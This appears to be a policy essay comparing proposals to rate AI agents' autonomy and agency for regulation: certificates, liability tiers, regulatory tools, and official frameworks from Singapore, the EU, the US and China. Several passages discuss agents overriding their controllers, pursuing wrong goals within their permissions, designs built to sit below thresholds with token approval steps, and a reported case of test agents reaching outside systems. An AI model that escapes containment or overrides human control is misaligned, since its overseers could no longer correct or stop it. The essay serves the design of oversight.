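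Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit a working agent along with an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate, which would state the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. In effect, the limit on autonomy depends on capability and surroundings, so Feng and colleagues don't really rely on a single dimension either.

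They would measure the level with an "assisted evaluation":

1. Choose a standard of success, T, and let the agent attempt the tasks alone. If it reaches T, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, let a user approve or reject its actions, as at level 4, and try again.
3. Keep adding help, one level at a time, until the agent reaches T. The help it needed determines its level.

This procedure could badly misjudge a weak agent that never asks for help. Such an agent would fail alone, need a lot of help to reach T, and receive a low autonomy level, even though its developer built it to run unsupervised. Feng and colleagues say that a less capable agent can act autonomously. Counting how often an agent goes ahead without asking, whether or not it succeeds, would fit their definition better.

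Liability law gives another reason to single out autonomy, since responsibility often depends on who was in control. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the think tank interface, uses British law on self-driving cars as its model. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, if a car runs a red light while driving itself, the company behind the system is responsible for the offence, not the person in the driver's seat. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

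Soder and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy for AI agents, with liability moving from users towards developers as the level rises. In their summary this shift begins at level 3, but in the body of the brief liability stays mainly with users through level 3 and shifts at levels 4 and 5. They would keep some liability on users even at level 5, because people might otherwise deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. They also suggest that level 5 agents might be risky enough for strict liability, under which someone pays for a harm even if they took reasonable care.

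The British precedent is of limited help because regulators must authorise a self-driving car before anyone uses it on the road, and AI agents have no comparable approval. Such cars were also not yet in use on British roads when Soder and colleagues wrote, so there was little evidence of how well the law worked. Their levels of autonomy combine several dimensions: who decides when and how the agent acts, how broad its functions are, and how freely it can reach outside tools. An agent with narrow functions but complete control over its own work therefore has no obvious place on the scale.

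*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should not build agents at the top level of its scale, which ranks systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the bottom level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the levels in between, the model picks between fixed branches, chooses tools, and decides whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code.

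Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows as people give up control. An inaccurate model that chooses tools may choose the wrong one, and in a task with many steps one error can lead to several more. With full autonomy, nothing limits how far the outcome can depart from what people wanted. They reached this view by analysing research, product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. Such material can reveal how autonomy might do harm, but it can't show how much the risk rises from one level to the next. They also acknowledge that agents become more helpful as they need less guidance. Their best reason for stopping short of full autonomy is therefore more specific. A system free to write and run any code might override the people controlling it, who could then no longer correct its other mistakes.

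Whether an agent counts as fully autonomous depends on the scale used. A programming assistant might write code and run it in a sealed-off part of the computer, asking its user's permission each time. It seems to be at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' table because it creates and runs new code, but their text defines full autonomy as doing so "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude it. On Feng and colleagues' scale it has low autonomy, since it consults the user before every action. A law against "fully autonomous agents" would have to specify which definition it uses.

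### What Boddy and Joseph's tools would need

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph propose four regulatory tools that would use their three dimensions of agency: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Each tool needs a different kind of measurement.

| Tool | Their comparison | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing before release | Stress tests for banks, crash tests for cars | Levels that mean the same for every company and hold up when testers try to break the system |
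| Limits for each domain | The risk categories of the EU AI Act | The degree of agency at which systems start to pursue unintended goals, and the risk in each domain |
| Insurance priced by agency | Insurers' campaign for airbags | How much each dimension adds to expected losses |
| Hard ceilings | Emission standards, limits on nuclear material | The level at which harm to a whole society becomes possible |

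Testing needs the least theory, because a regulator could compare two companies' agents without knowing exactly how dangerous either was, provided the readings were comparable. Boddy and Joseph hope to make them comparable by calibrating their sliders so that one unit of push moves a reading by one standard deviation (a measure of how much readings vary) on a set of calibration tasks. But if the standard deviation comes from each model's own readings, the unit may differ between models. If a model was stubborn on every task, its readings would vary little, so pushing them down by one unit might leave it almost as stubborn as before.

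Domain limits require more than a measure of agency, because there may be no particular degree of agency at which systems begin to go wrong. Boddy and Joseph say that the risk from misaligned systems grows with capability, but they deliberately exclude capability from their measure. The same limit could then be too strict for a weak model and too loose for a strong one. Boddy and Joseph could answer that policymakers should set lower limits for more capable systems. That seems right, but policymakers would then have to measure capability as well.

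Insurance has the advantage of not needing a threshold, since a premium can rise gradually. Regulators would set a minimum level of cover, and companies could reduce their premiums by adding safety mechanisms. The main obstacle is a lack of data on how often agents fail and what the failures cost.

A ceiling is harder to justify than any of the others because a government can't wait for a catastrophe to learn where to set it, whereas an insurer can correct a premium that turns out too low. Boddy and Joseph reply that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies strict limits. That supports a low ceiling, but the government would still need a reliable way to tell which systems are above it.

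### What official texts use

Official texts mostly avoid these problems by not rating agency. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares official guidance on managing the risks of agents with what companies do, and sets out ten principles. Under the first, least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its current task needs. The others include traceable identity, records that investigators can check, and a way for people to interrupt the agent.

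The table gives examples that the companion report cites. The EU AI Act is law, while most of the other texts are guidance or draft standards.

| Jurisdiction | Permissions | Traceability | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Limit the tools available to each agent | Give agents identities that show who is accountable | Human approval before sensitive actions |
| EU (high-risk systems) | No specific rule cited | Automatic logs over the system's lifetime | People can override the system or stop it |
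| US | Graded levels of trust for tool use | Work on agent identity and authorisation | Review of risk and capability thresholds before deployment |
| China | No administrator privileges | Logs of system and user activity | "Circuit breakers" for highly autonomous operations |

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI names four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. All four concern what an agent is about to do rather than its degree of agency. For example, an assistant can be allowed to read a customer's file but need permission to delete it. This has a practical advantage over using an agency profile, because the rule applies to each deletion even if nobody has rated the assistant.

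The EU AI Act doesn't rate agency. Its rules for high-risk systems depend largely on what people use a system for, and its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models depend on capability. Soder and colleagues consider capability a poor guide to risk unless regulators also know how much control users have.

Some official schemes grade systems. A Chinese safety framework classifies them by the importance of the setting, their level of intelligence and the scale of their deployment. The importance of the setting is close to part of efficacy, and the scale of deployment would add the number of users, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix leaves out. Singapore's Government Technology Agency grades agents by their capabilities. Under one of the ten principles, developers should also match their tests and release criteria to an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its domain and the scope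 of its capabilities. The companion report cites Kasirzadeh and Gabriel on this principle, but only for the general point that checking gets harder and oversight matters more as all four dimensions rise, and doesn't take up their idea of a different duty for each dimension.

Direct rules are easier to enforce because an inspector can check a permission setting or a log without a theory of agency. But they don't determine how strict to be. Somebody still has to define "sensitive actions", and a hospital with thousands of agents will probably want to grade the agents before deciding which to watch most closely.

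Direct rules also do less to address goals. The companion report's controls are meant for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and it doesn't cover agents that work exactly as their engineers built them but effectively pursue the wrong goal. Such an agent might stay within its permissions, keep perfect records and still do harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use goal complexity to address this problem, so it may add the most to official texts even though it has the least support in them.

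### Changing tools, designing to the threshold and failed containment

A rating can go out of date within a day if someone gives an agent a new tool. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a change to the tools or the environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then apply again, with a faster procedure for minor updates. This works if a person makes the change and reports it, but agents that keep memories can also drift while their tools stay the same. The companion report therefore recommends continuous monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's self-reports, and saved copies of its memory that operators can restore. Amazon's cloud division has proposed that systems automatically lose some autonomy when they detect a security problem. Under these measures, a rating can lapse between inspections, which seems necessary for agents that change this quickly.

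Developers may also design agents to fall just below a threshold, which is sometimes the rule's purpose. Soder and colleagues hope that stricter liability at level 5 will lead companies to build agents at level 3 or 4 instead, with features such as user approval for financial transactions. This becomes a problem when a company adds an approval step that nobody takes seriously. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only one simple approval to start earning its own revenue is about as risky as one that needs none. People who see many requests also get used to clicking "yes", a problem that Anthropic and Perplexity have both raised with US officials. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI, so a certificate at level 4 doesn't guarantee that a person approves anything.

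A regulator could require a human approver and occasionally insert a request that should be refused, to check whether the approver refuses it. Attaching separate duties to each dimension also helps. A company that adds a token approval step to lower its agent's autonomy rating might escape some oversight, but the safety requirements attached to efficacy would still apply. If every duty depended on an autonomy threshold, the same step could remove them all.

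Containment poses a more serious problem, because several of these proposals have looser requirements for agents that can't reach the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make containment a condition for full autonomy, and Feng and colleagues say it may justify careful development at level 5. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents being tested had reached outside systems the month before. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, an evaluator who mistakes a physical environment for a simulated one can rate an agent's efficacy two levels too low.

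A correct rating would have triggered the right duties, but an inspector has to rate the system before anyone knows whether the barrier will hold. It would be safer to rate the system twice, once as if the barrier works and once as if it fails. The first rating could determine how closely people supervise the agent's ordinary work, and the second how strong the barrier must be and who has to test it. A basic barrier might be enough for an agent that could do little damage outside it, but if an agent could do a great deal of damage, independent experts would need to try to break its barrier before the agent ran at all.
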